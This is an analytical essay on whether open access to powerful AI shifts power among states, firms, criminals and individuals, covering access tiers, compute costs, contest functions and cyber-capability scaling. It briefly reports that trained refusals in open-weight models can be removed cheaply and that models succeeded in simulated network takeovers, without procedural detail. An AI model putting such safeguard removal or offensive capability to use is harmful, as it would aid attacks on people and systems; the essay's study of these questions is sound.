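# Does open access to powerful AI shift the balance of power between states, firms, criminals and individuals?

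## What do "open access" and "balance of power" mean here?

Open access to AI means that anyone can use an AI system, either through a public service or by downloading it. The balance of power is the distribution of strength among parties whose aims conflict, here states, firms, criminals and private individuals. People have debated for several years how open access affects that balance. Foreign Policy's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023) discussed whether AI would concentrate power in a few hands, as nuclear weapons did, or spread as widely as smartphones.

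### Models, weights and compute

The systems discussed here are general-purpose AI models, programs that can write, translate, produce computer code and, with the right software around them, carry out tasks on a computer. Each model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each part of its network affects the next. Together, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run or alter the model.

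Training sets the model's weights. The developer feeds in an enormous quantity of text, images and other examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power used to create a model is called its training compute, and the developer uses it once.

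Using the model also takes computing power. Each time someone asks a question, a computer runs it through the finished weights to produce an answer. This step is called inference, and the computing power it uses is called inference compute. The work is usually measured in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its model Claude Fable 5. At those rates, putting a 100,000-token book through the model costs about a dollar, and a 1,000-token reply costs five cents.

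Inference compute matters more now because many recent models are "reasoning" systems, which produce intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps use more computing power, but they have greatly improved performance in mathematics, coding and science. So two people with the same model weights can get different amounts of help from them if one can afford to run the model for longer.

### Who can refuse, watch or withdraw

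A developer with a finished model can keep it in-house, share it with selected users, let the public use it or release the weights for anyone to download. These four forms of access are enough for questions about power, but finer scales exist. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Brammer (2023) distinguished seven levels, from a fully closed model to one with every component free to download. Such scales rest on the idea that each step towards openness gives up some control, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to the researcher Irene Solaiman.

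| Form of access | Who can use the model | Who can refuse a user | Who can watch the use | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Restricted | Recipients whom the developer or a government chooses | The developer or the government | The developer, if the model stays on its computers | The developer or the government, unless recipients hold the weights |
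| Hosted | Members of the public who accept the provider's terms | The provider | The provider | The provider, or a government with authority over it |
| Open-weight | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody, after release | Only whoever runs the copy | Nobody |

Outsiders know least about how companies use AI internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the gaps in the evidence, noting that companies run systems in-house that nobody outside understands or uses.

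Anthropic's June 2026 release offers the easiest comparison of restricted and hosted access, because the company provided one underlying model in both forms. It gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards that block cybersecurity work, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. If a classifier flagged a request as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and less capable model answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

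OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, similarly gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic kept its own division for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

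Users can lose access to a hosted model overnight, and the provider may have little say in it. On June 12, 2026, days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, after nearly three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

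No government can do that to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A current example is Muse Glimmer, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, was opening in August 2026 (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). While a model is closed, its developer can update safety filters, cut off users, monitor them or shut the whole system down (Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). Once it is open, the developer can do none of these things to other people's copies.

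The substitutes for that control are weak. Training can make a model refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can train the refusals away. Brammer cites researchers who did this to one of Meta's models in 2023 for less than $200. Licences can forbid particular uses, but Meta's forbade military use and Chinese military users allegedly used its models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. Developers can also try to restrict who downloads a model. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, but the weights were on the open internet a week after it began taking requests.

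"Open-weight" implies less openness than "open source", the term that companies often prefer. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and much of the code, so a downloader can run and change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. This limits how far a download shifts power, because the downloader benefits from training compute that someone else paid for and, without a comparable budget, depends on that developer or a rival for the next model. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware to run.

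Open access here covers both public use of hosted models and open-weight models. The two can look much the same to an ordinary user until a provider or government objects to what the user is doing.

### Power, and the difference between gaining and gaining ground

Power here means the ability to get results that others would prevent if they could, so it is narrower than capability. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes an AI agent that plans baking recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. The agent makes baking easier for the family but gives them no more power, because nobody was trying to stop them from baking.

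When people face opponents, their success depends partly on how strong those opponents are, and the opponents may have the same AI. We therefore need to separate absolute gain, which is doing better than before, from relative gain, which is doing better against someone else.

Suppose a small town has two plumbers. Ann sends out 10 quotes a week, and Ben, who employs an office assistant, sends out 20. The town has 12 jobs a week, which the plumbers win in proportion to their quotes, so Ann gets 4 and Ben gets 8. Then both start using the same AI service to prepare quotes. Ann doubles her quotes to 20. Ben triples his to 60, because his assistant has time to pass on more enquiries and check more drafts. Quotes now arrive quickly, so more households go ahead with repairs, and the town's jobs rise to 20 a week. Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 15.

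Everybody has gained. The households have their repairs, and Ann has one more job a week than before. But her share of the work has fallen from a third to a quarter. If the number of jobs had stayed at 12, she would have only 3, fewer than before she had AI, even though she is twice as productive and uses the same model as Ben.

That last version is a contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so only relative strength matters. Lawsuits, elections and break-ins at a bank's computer network are all contests. Much of what people do with AI is not. For example, a person who learns Portuguese takes nothing from anyone else. Open access can therefore be good for people without making them more powerful.

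### The actors and what they bring

Ben's assistant is a complement, something that makes AI more useful to whoever has it. Six complements matter most for the balance of power.

- **Compute** lets its owner run more copies of a model, or run each for longer.
- **Money** buys compute and tokens, and most of the other things on this list.
- **Expertise** helps a user to set the right task and to notice when the answer is wrong.
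- **Data**, such as a bank's transaction records, gives the model something to work on that rivals lack.
- **Organisation** means staff and procedures that can turn an answer into action.
- **Legal authority** is the right to compel: to search, arrest, tax, freeze an account or, as in June 2026, to have a model switched off.

States hold almost all legal authority, and the larger ones also have plenty of the other resources. Firms range from Ann's plumbing business to the AI developers, which differ from other firms because they decide who else gets access and on what terms. A large company typically has money, staff and private data, but it must obey the law and answer to regulators. Individuals mostly have their own time and their knowledge of their own affairs. Criminals also lack legal authority, but they ignore the rules that slow down a bank or a police force, and they can pick their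 targets.

These groups are rough. A criminal may be one person with a laptop or a gang with departments, and some hackers work for governments. Zhang describes hostile users by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Most of these match a complement above. Time is an addition, and it matters because a group that can spend years on a plan can try many more approaches than one that needs a result this month. Brammer judged in 2023 that leading AI developers generally have more resources and expertise than their users, including malicious groups. However, the usual victim of a crime has far less of both than a leading AI developer.

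### Why "concentrate or spread" has several answers

Billions of people own a smartphone and have gained some of the power that comes with it, but control over the phones has become concentrated in Apple and Google, whose software runs on nearly all of them. Asking whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or smartphones suggests a single scale, which smartphones themselves don't fit neatly.

The four kinds of actor form six pairings, such as states against criminals or firms against individuals, and there are also rivalries within each kind. Open access could shift these balances in different directions at once. Criminals might gain on the police, which would spread power away from states, while the biggest firms pulled away from the small ones. Tse and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among firms, let developing regions take part in building AI, and give more people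 a say in how others develop and govern it. They group these benefits together as "diffusion of power", but the benefits concern different parties, and any one of them could happen without the others.

One of two broad expectations in the debate is that open access spreads power, because it gives the weak a tool they never had. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, an AI better than any human one. He argues that if only one person had it, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had it, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other. He uses such examples to argue more generally that a balance of power is the basis of safety.

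The opposing view is that open access puts the strong further ahead, because AI multiplies what its user already has. Everyone may have the same model, but a large company or a government can run many more copies of it, give them better data and put more people to work on the results. Foreign Policy also saw concentration at an earlier stage, because the hardware needed to train large models costs so much. Zuckerberg's essay describes the multiplying effect too, but treats it as reassuring. He expects police forces and armies to have more compute than the people they guard against, and so to get more intelligence out of the same models.

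## If everyone has the same model, does the side with more computing power still win?

Zuckerberg's reassurance about police forces depends on the assumption that more compute keeps improving results, however much someone already has. That is true for some tasks, but for others a few hundred dollars' worth of compute achieves about as much as a million dollars' worth, so a rich opponent gains little by spending more.

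### How a bigger budget gets more from a model

The simplest way to use more computing power is to let the model work for longer. With a higher token limit, a reasoning model can write more steps, and a model working as an agent can run more commands, read the results and change its plan before the software stops it. Long runs used to fail because the model lost track of what it had already done. Many agents now use compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of the record with a summary so the work can continue.

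A user can also run the same task many times and keep the best result. A model's output is partly random, so two runs may approach the task differently. This works well if somebody can easily tell which result is right, as with a computer program that passes or fails its tests. It works less well for a business plan, because choosing the best of fifty drafts may take more judgement than writing one.

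Large jobs can also be split among many agents working at once. A hundred agents that each read 50 contracts cost about as much as one agent that reads all 5,000, but they finish in about a hundredth of the time. That speed is valuable to someone with a deadline or a rival, but splitting the work saves little time if each step depends on the one before.

### What larger budgets have bought in tests

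Most of the measurements come from computer security, where tasks have a clear end, such as finding a string of text hidden in a protected system. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published some of the most useful figures in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security firm Irregular each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on their own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models succeeded more often with larger budgets, and newer models made better use of them than older ones. Models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

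Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase in tokens is between four and five doublings, so each one adds a little over five points. But the first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens, and the last takes 25 million.

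Even so, many private individuals could afford these runs. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and every run cost less than $60. AISI also found that as the token budget grew, the cost per success fell at first and then rose, because a model that has not succeeded by late in a run has often made a mistake it cannot recover from or taken an approach that will not work. Past that point, it is cheaper to start a new run. AISI cautions that this pattern may not hold outside security, and that results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest it may not hold for all software engineering.

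Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, measured the gain from a larger token budget in human working time. It applied METR's "time horizon" method, using 291 offensive security tasks and ten professional experts. The method labels each task with the time a skilled person needs for it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

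With five times the tokens, the model could therefore handle tasks more than three times as long, but the extra tokens probably explain only part of that gain. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, indicates that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. The model got a second attempt at each of those tasks as well as a bigger budget, and a second attempt alone would have produced some successes. The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation from a fitted curve, because the longest tasks in the summary's list take people less than seven hours.

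Other tests show where extra spending stops helping. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models on attack and defence under budgets set in dollars. On 39 hacking challenges, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 76.1% of the time with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. The defensive test asked models to investigate two staged attacks by searching a company's security records. Doubling the cap on this test from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the same model's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, because it made more searches without choosing better ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% at the lower cap, so switching to a better model helped far more than doubling the weaker model's budget.

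Code-breaking shows a similar ceiling. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 succeeded on 42 of the 49 tasks in the easiest tier when given two hours per task, and on 47 when given sixteen. The extra time also let it break some harder schemes, but when those schemes were at full strength, it mostly exploited faults in how programmers had implemented them. The additional hours helped the model build and run attacks it already understood, but did little to give it new ideas. On another set of security tasks, AISI caps token use at 2.5 million, partly because the latest models would otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

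### When someone can check the answer

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a computer can check each answer with very little computation. Each attempt has a 0.9 chance of failing, so the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Ten attempts therefore give about a 65% chance of at least one success. In general, if each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

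In the table, each attempt costs $10, about the average cost of an AISI run. The table also includes a harder problem, which each attempt has a 1% chance of solving.

| Attempts | Cost | Chance of success if *p* = 10% | Chance of success if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | $100 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | $500 | 99.5% | 39% |
| 100 | $1,000 | 99.997% | 63% |
| 500 | $5,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

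On the easier problem, someone with $500 already reaches 99.5%, so someone with $1,000,000 can do at most half a percentage point better. Equal access to the model therefore produces nearly equal results, even though one budget is 2,000 times the other. Problems of this kind include proving a theorem in a form that a computer can verify and repairing a program with a good set of tests.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not entirely independent because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. The fiftieth attempt is therefore usually less useful than the second. If the model lacks the understanding that a problem requires, *p* is zero and no number of attempts will help. This limit applies to everyone using the model, however much computing power they can afford.

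A high price per attempt can still shut people out. In an AISI test, models tried to take over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step job that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, and *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026) reports that each attempt used 100 million tokens and cost $12,500. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but if it is 30%, five attempts for $62,500 would give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten for $125,000 would give 97%. A company with $1 million to spend would therefore do about as well as one with $1 billion, while a person with $100 could not pay for even one-hundredth of an attempt. Falling prices will let more people pay over time, but at any given time some will be unable to.

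### When the other side is spending too

In a contest there is no fixed standard to reach. A legal argument that would have won last year may lose this year because the other side's has improved as well. Economists describe such situations with contest functions, formulas that turn each side's effort into a chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review where these formulas come from and how researchers estimate them. One widely used version puts the chance of winning for a side that spends *x* against a side that spends *y* at

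*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

The number *r* measures how strongly spending affects the result. If *r* is 0, spending makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If *r* is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. For the plumbers Ann and Ben, *r* was 1, because they won jobs in proportion to the number of quotes they sent.

At Claude Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a side with $1,000,000 to spend on AI could buy 20 billion tokens, while a side with $100 could buy 2 million.

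| Value of *r* | Richer side's chance with twice the budget | Richer side's chance with $1,000,000 against $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 99.99% |

Depending on *r*, the same gap in spending can mean a modest advantage or near-certain victory. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two budgets, so if each dollar buys ten times as much compute for both sides, their chances don't change. With a checkable task, the same change would help the poorer user a great deal.

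Board games provide some of the cleanest measurements of *r* because researchers can set both players' compute and run as many games as they like. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones found that an AI player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time in Hex, a strategy game without draws, which matches an *r* of about 1. Jones compares this to a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that Hex may work similarly, with each player searching a pool of strategies whose size depends on its compute.

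This picture also helps explain why *r* might be lower elsewhere. If a model's later ideas mostly repeat its earlier ones, extra compute adds few new numbers to the draw. At an *r* of 0.2, ten times the compute is equivalent to only about 1.6 times as many new ideas.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and in Pentago, another board game. Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating, the scale used in chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that Elo is a logarithmic scale of the strength that goes into the contest formula. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of Elo points, then each doubling multiplies the player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, even though the returns may seem to be diminishing. An advantage over an opponent can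 therefore keep growing, whereas a test score has to level off as it nears 100%.

Outside games, *r* is seldom known. To estimate it, a researcher needs many similar contests and a record of what both sides spent, but litigants and political campaigns have good reasons to hide how they use AI. Spending also depends on the expected result. A company may spend heavily on a lawsuit because its case is weak, and a simple comparison would then make spending look useless or even harmful. Jia and colleagues discuss this problem, known as endogeneity, along with shortages of data and the difficulty of telling rival formulas apart. The values of 0.05 and 0.2 in the table are therefore illustrations. *r* may also change with the amounts spent, so an estimate from contests between small firms might be a poor guide to one in which one side spends a million dollars and the other a hundred.

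Rough guesses are still reasonable. Bidding for many small contracts probably has a fairly high *r*, since each extra bid is another chance to win. A dispute over an unpaid invoice probably has a low one, because the signed agreement settles most of it and extra pages of argument add little. A large patent case, with decades of technical documents to search, gives the richer side many more useful ways to spend its money. Much of financial trading is also a contest.

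### Computer security could go either way

Finding a weakness in a program is a checkable task, since the attack either works or fails. It is also a contest, because attackers and defenders are searching the same program. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* treats the contest as more important. It notes that AISI saw no sign of diminishing returns with up to 100 million tokens, and concludes that defenders must use more tokens finding weaknesses than attackers will use exploiting them. The title refers to the system behind Bitcoin, in which the computer that does the most calculation is most likely to win.

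The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks the comparison is wrong. A program has a limited number of meaningfully different paths for a model to explore, so repeated runs eventually cover everything that model is able to see. After that, finding more flaws takes a more intelligent model. As an example, antirez uses a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that appears only when several small errors combine. In antirez's own trials, weaker models sometimes flagged one of the errors but did not understand how they fitted together, and antirez argues that they still wouldn't however many times they ran.

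The disagreement comes down to whether a program's weaknesses run out. If they do, a defender can search until the model finds nothing more, and an attacker with the same model gains nothing from a hundred times the budget. That search may be expensive, but its cost does not rise with the attacker's wealth. If weaknesses keep turning up, the richer side keeps its advantage. Neither AISI's network test nor antirez's evidence shows which is true. The test measured progress through one simulated attack, not whether a search for flaws in a program eventually stops finding new ones, and antirez's evidence is a single flaw.

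antirez's view is the more encouraging one when both sides have the same model, since they face the same limit, but it makes differences between models more worrying. antirez expects the winners in security to be those with better models and faster access to them.

### Who has the compute

The budgets of $1,000,000 and $100 were invented, but real differences are much larger. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It compares chips by how many operations per second they can perform at their peak, which is an imperfect guide to real performance, and its figures leave out chips smuggled into China.

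Owners often rent their chips to others, so Epoch AI also estimates who uses them. The figures below, from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
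| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimated compute ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI's compute is easier to estimate because it has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres use. Google and Meta divide their chips among AI research, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers, and outsiders have to guess at the split. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI is not a neutral source because it competes with Anthropic.

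OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and serving its products. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 870,000, served around a billion users, which is about 1,150 people per H100-equivalent. The company's researchers had about as much compute as all those users combined, and they seem to be finding more uses for it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of their coding-agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, has recently doubled roughly every month.

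### Free, paid and priority use

AI developers mostly share out the remaining compute by price. Free users typically get limited use, sometimes with a less capable model, and subscribers get higher limits. Software developers and businesses usually pay by the token and can use as much as they can afford, within the provider's limits. Some providers also charge extra for priority, which gives faster answers when the system is busy.

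Users can also get a lower price by sharing their data. Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its model Muse Spark 1.3 if the customer's data stays private. Customers who let Meta train on their data pay $0.10 and $0.20, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) in *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI*. At the private rate, $100 buys about 24 million output tokens, compared with 500 million at the data-sharing rate. That is a large gain for someone without much money, but in a lawsuit or a business negotiation, the documents that would be most useful to the model are often the ones a person least wants to share.

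In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want to pay for more compute. He says the auction will give everyone the lowest possible price while directing capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. In this kind of auction, the price rises and falls with demand, so someone who can wait until the middle of the night may pay less.

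However, an auction measures value by what people are willing to pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. A tenant fighting eviction may need an hour of compute more than the landlord's lawyers do and still be outbid. If both sides are preparing for the same hearing, they may need compute on the same day, and each side's bids will raise the price for the other. Scarcity makes this more likely, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that token demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

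A generous free tier would help the tenant, but how much again depends on *r*. Suppose it raises the tenant's compute from $100 worth to $1,000 worth, while the richer side still spends $1,000,000. The richer side's chance of winning falls from 86% to 80% if *r* is 0.2, but only from 99.99% to 99.9% if *r* is 1.

### Does renting remove the inequality?

Owning chips arguably matters less than it seems. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, yet they are among the leading AI developers. The five largest users together probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which leaves plenty for others. Anyone who needs a powerful computer for an afternoon can rent one.

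This argument is largely right for tasks where answers can be checked. A small firm that needs $500 worth of attempts can buy them today and stop when it has its answer, and owning a million chips would not improve the result much.

When both sides in a contest rent their chips, the difference in their computing power depends on how much each can spend. During 2024, an H100 on a one-year contract cost a little over $2 an hour. At a round $2, a side with $100 can rent one chip for 50 hours, while a side with $1,000,000 can rent 57 chips for a year, or 10,000 times as much computing time.

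The largest cloud customers can also get better terms. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion. OpenAI mostly uses long-term contracts, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably pays less than the market rate, partly because of multi-year discounts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of that year and May. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the increase, which everyone else who rents has to pay.

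A company that rents computing power also depends on the owner's willingness to renew the contract. Anthropic rents from Google and from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and both companies develop competing models. They have earned a great deal from renting to Anthropic so far, but when a contract ends they can keep the chips for themselves.

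## How fast do falling costs let small users catch up?

Compute prices limit what a small budget can buy at any given time. Over a few years, though, the price of a particular result can fall so far that a dental practice can afford what only OpenAI could before. The practice has then caught up with where OpenAI was a few years earlier, but it may be no closer to where OpenAI is now, because OpenAI has benefited from the same falling prices.

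### Cheaper training helps every budget at once

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. By 2021 it cost about $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask who benefits from this kind of fall. It has two causes: chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. The paper combines them in one formula,

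*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into calculations, *f*ₐ converts calculations into performance, and *p* is the performance of the finished model. As chips and algorithms improve, the same *i* gives a higher *p*.

That improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also means that any given budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

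The paper's main example has a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model good enough to have a certain "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, the large developer reaches Capability X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, cheaper training has also taken the large developer well past X, perhaps to a new capability that nobody else has, so the three are still in the same order even though they all have X.

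The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions. The largest developers widen their lead by raising their budgets fastest, keeping some of their algorithms secret and, in several cases, designing their own chips. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. But people can also use models they didn't train, and when a developer publishes a model's weights, others don't have to pay to train it.

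The leader's advantage can also shrink because there is little room left for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a noticeably better digit reader, and smaller developers have had time to catch up. Even then, the leader may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient, and in contests such as trading or litigation, a very small edge may be enough to win.

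### The argument that small budgets converge on large ones

Digit reading is a narrow job. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that general-purpose language models are heading for a similar ceiling. A "meek" model is one that somebody trains or runs on a small budget. The three MIT researchers measure models by their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, and they use a published formula for how loss falls with training compute *C*:

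*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so early increases reduce the loss much more than later ones.

Now take two developers who each start with $1,000. The small one spends $1,000 on every new model, while the large one multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, chips do 1.4 times as much per dollar for both of them, and better algorithms make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year without any extra spending, and the large developer's grows about fourteenfold. The formula then gives these results:

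| Years since the budgets were equal | Large developer's budget | Small developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the large developer keeps outspending the small one by an ever greater multiple. If the exponent is 0.057, an older estimate, instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

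A second version of the argument is closer to open access, because it concerns people who only want to use a model. It assumes they can spend a fixed sum per token, and that each year a dollar can run a model nine times as large as the year before, a rate taken from the slowest price decline the researchers found. In their formula, being able to run a model ten times larger is equivalent to having about a hundred times as much training compute, because developers usually train larger models on more data as well. The gap therefore closes much sooner, and it reaches zero once users can afford to run the best model. That last step also requires access to the model, so lower token prices don't help if its developer keeps it in-house.

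Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. On a test of general knowledge, the gap between the best model at any price and the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had narrowed quickly. When they instead compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

Their formula describes models that learn by imitating human text. They are unsure whether it also holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever worked. This question has mattered more since 2025, as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning. A small gap in loss can also accompany a large gap in skill. Very few tokens in ordinary writing depend on arithmetic, so a model that can do arithmetic predicts text only slightly better than one that can't.

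### What would decide between the two

The two papers reach different conclusions, but both find that large developers reach new capabilities first and small developers eventually reach them too. The main question is whether large developers' remaining lead is worth anything, which depends on what people want from the model.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the 2026 follow-up by the MIT group, formalizes this as a theorem. If a measure of performance has a maximum, as a test score does, the performance gap between a fast-growing and a slow-growing compute budget always closes eventually. If the measure has no maximum, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

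However, the same ability can often be measured in both ways. Suppose a small developer's model makes a mistake on 2% of the steps in a job, a large developer's model makes one on 1%, and a single mistake ruins the job. Some years later, both error rates are a tenth as high.

| | Small developer's model | Large developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step job, at first | 82% | 90% |
| Success on a 10-step job, later | 98% | 99% |
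| Length of job it finishes half the time, at first | 34 steps | 69 steps |
| Length of job it finishes half the time, later | 346 steps | 693 steps |

Whether small models are catching up depends on what the user wants to do. It will soon make no difference which model someone uses for ten-step jobs, but for someone who wants to hand over whole projects, the gap between small and larger models grows from 35 steps to nearly 350.

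Many everyday uses reach a point where a better model adds little. A translated menu, for example, can't get much better than correct. The same is true of some dangerous uses. Once a model can reliably help someone reproduce a known software flaw, further improvement matters less, and people with small budgets will eventually be able to afford that ability. Other dangerous abilities have no obvious limit, such as how many targets someone can attack at once or how well they can adapt to a defender who fights back.

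In winner-takes-all contests, capabilities may converge without rewards converging. If a government contract goes to whoever has the best model, the leader can win every time, however small its lead. The theorem also concerns only the long run. Even where the gap is certain to close, it widens first, possibly for years.

### How fast prices are falling

The best current estimate is that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold every year. It comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. Over a three-year period, the researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Just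 under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000,000 today gets cheaper like this:

| Years from now | Cost of the task | How many a $1,000,000 budget buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 | $77,000 | 13 |
| 2 | $5,900 | 169 |
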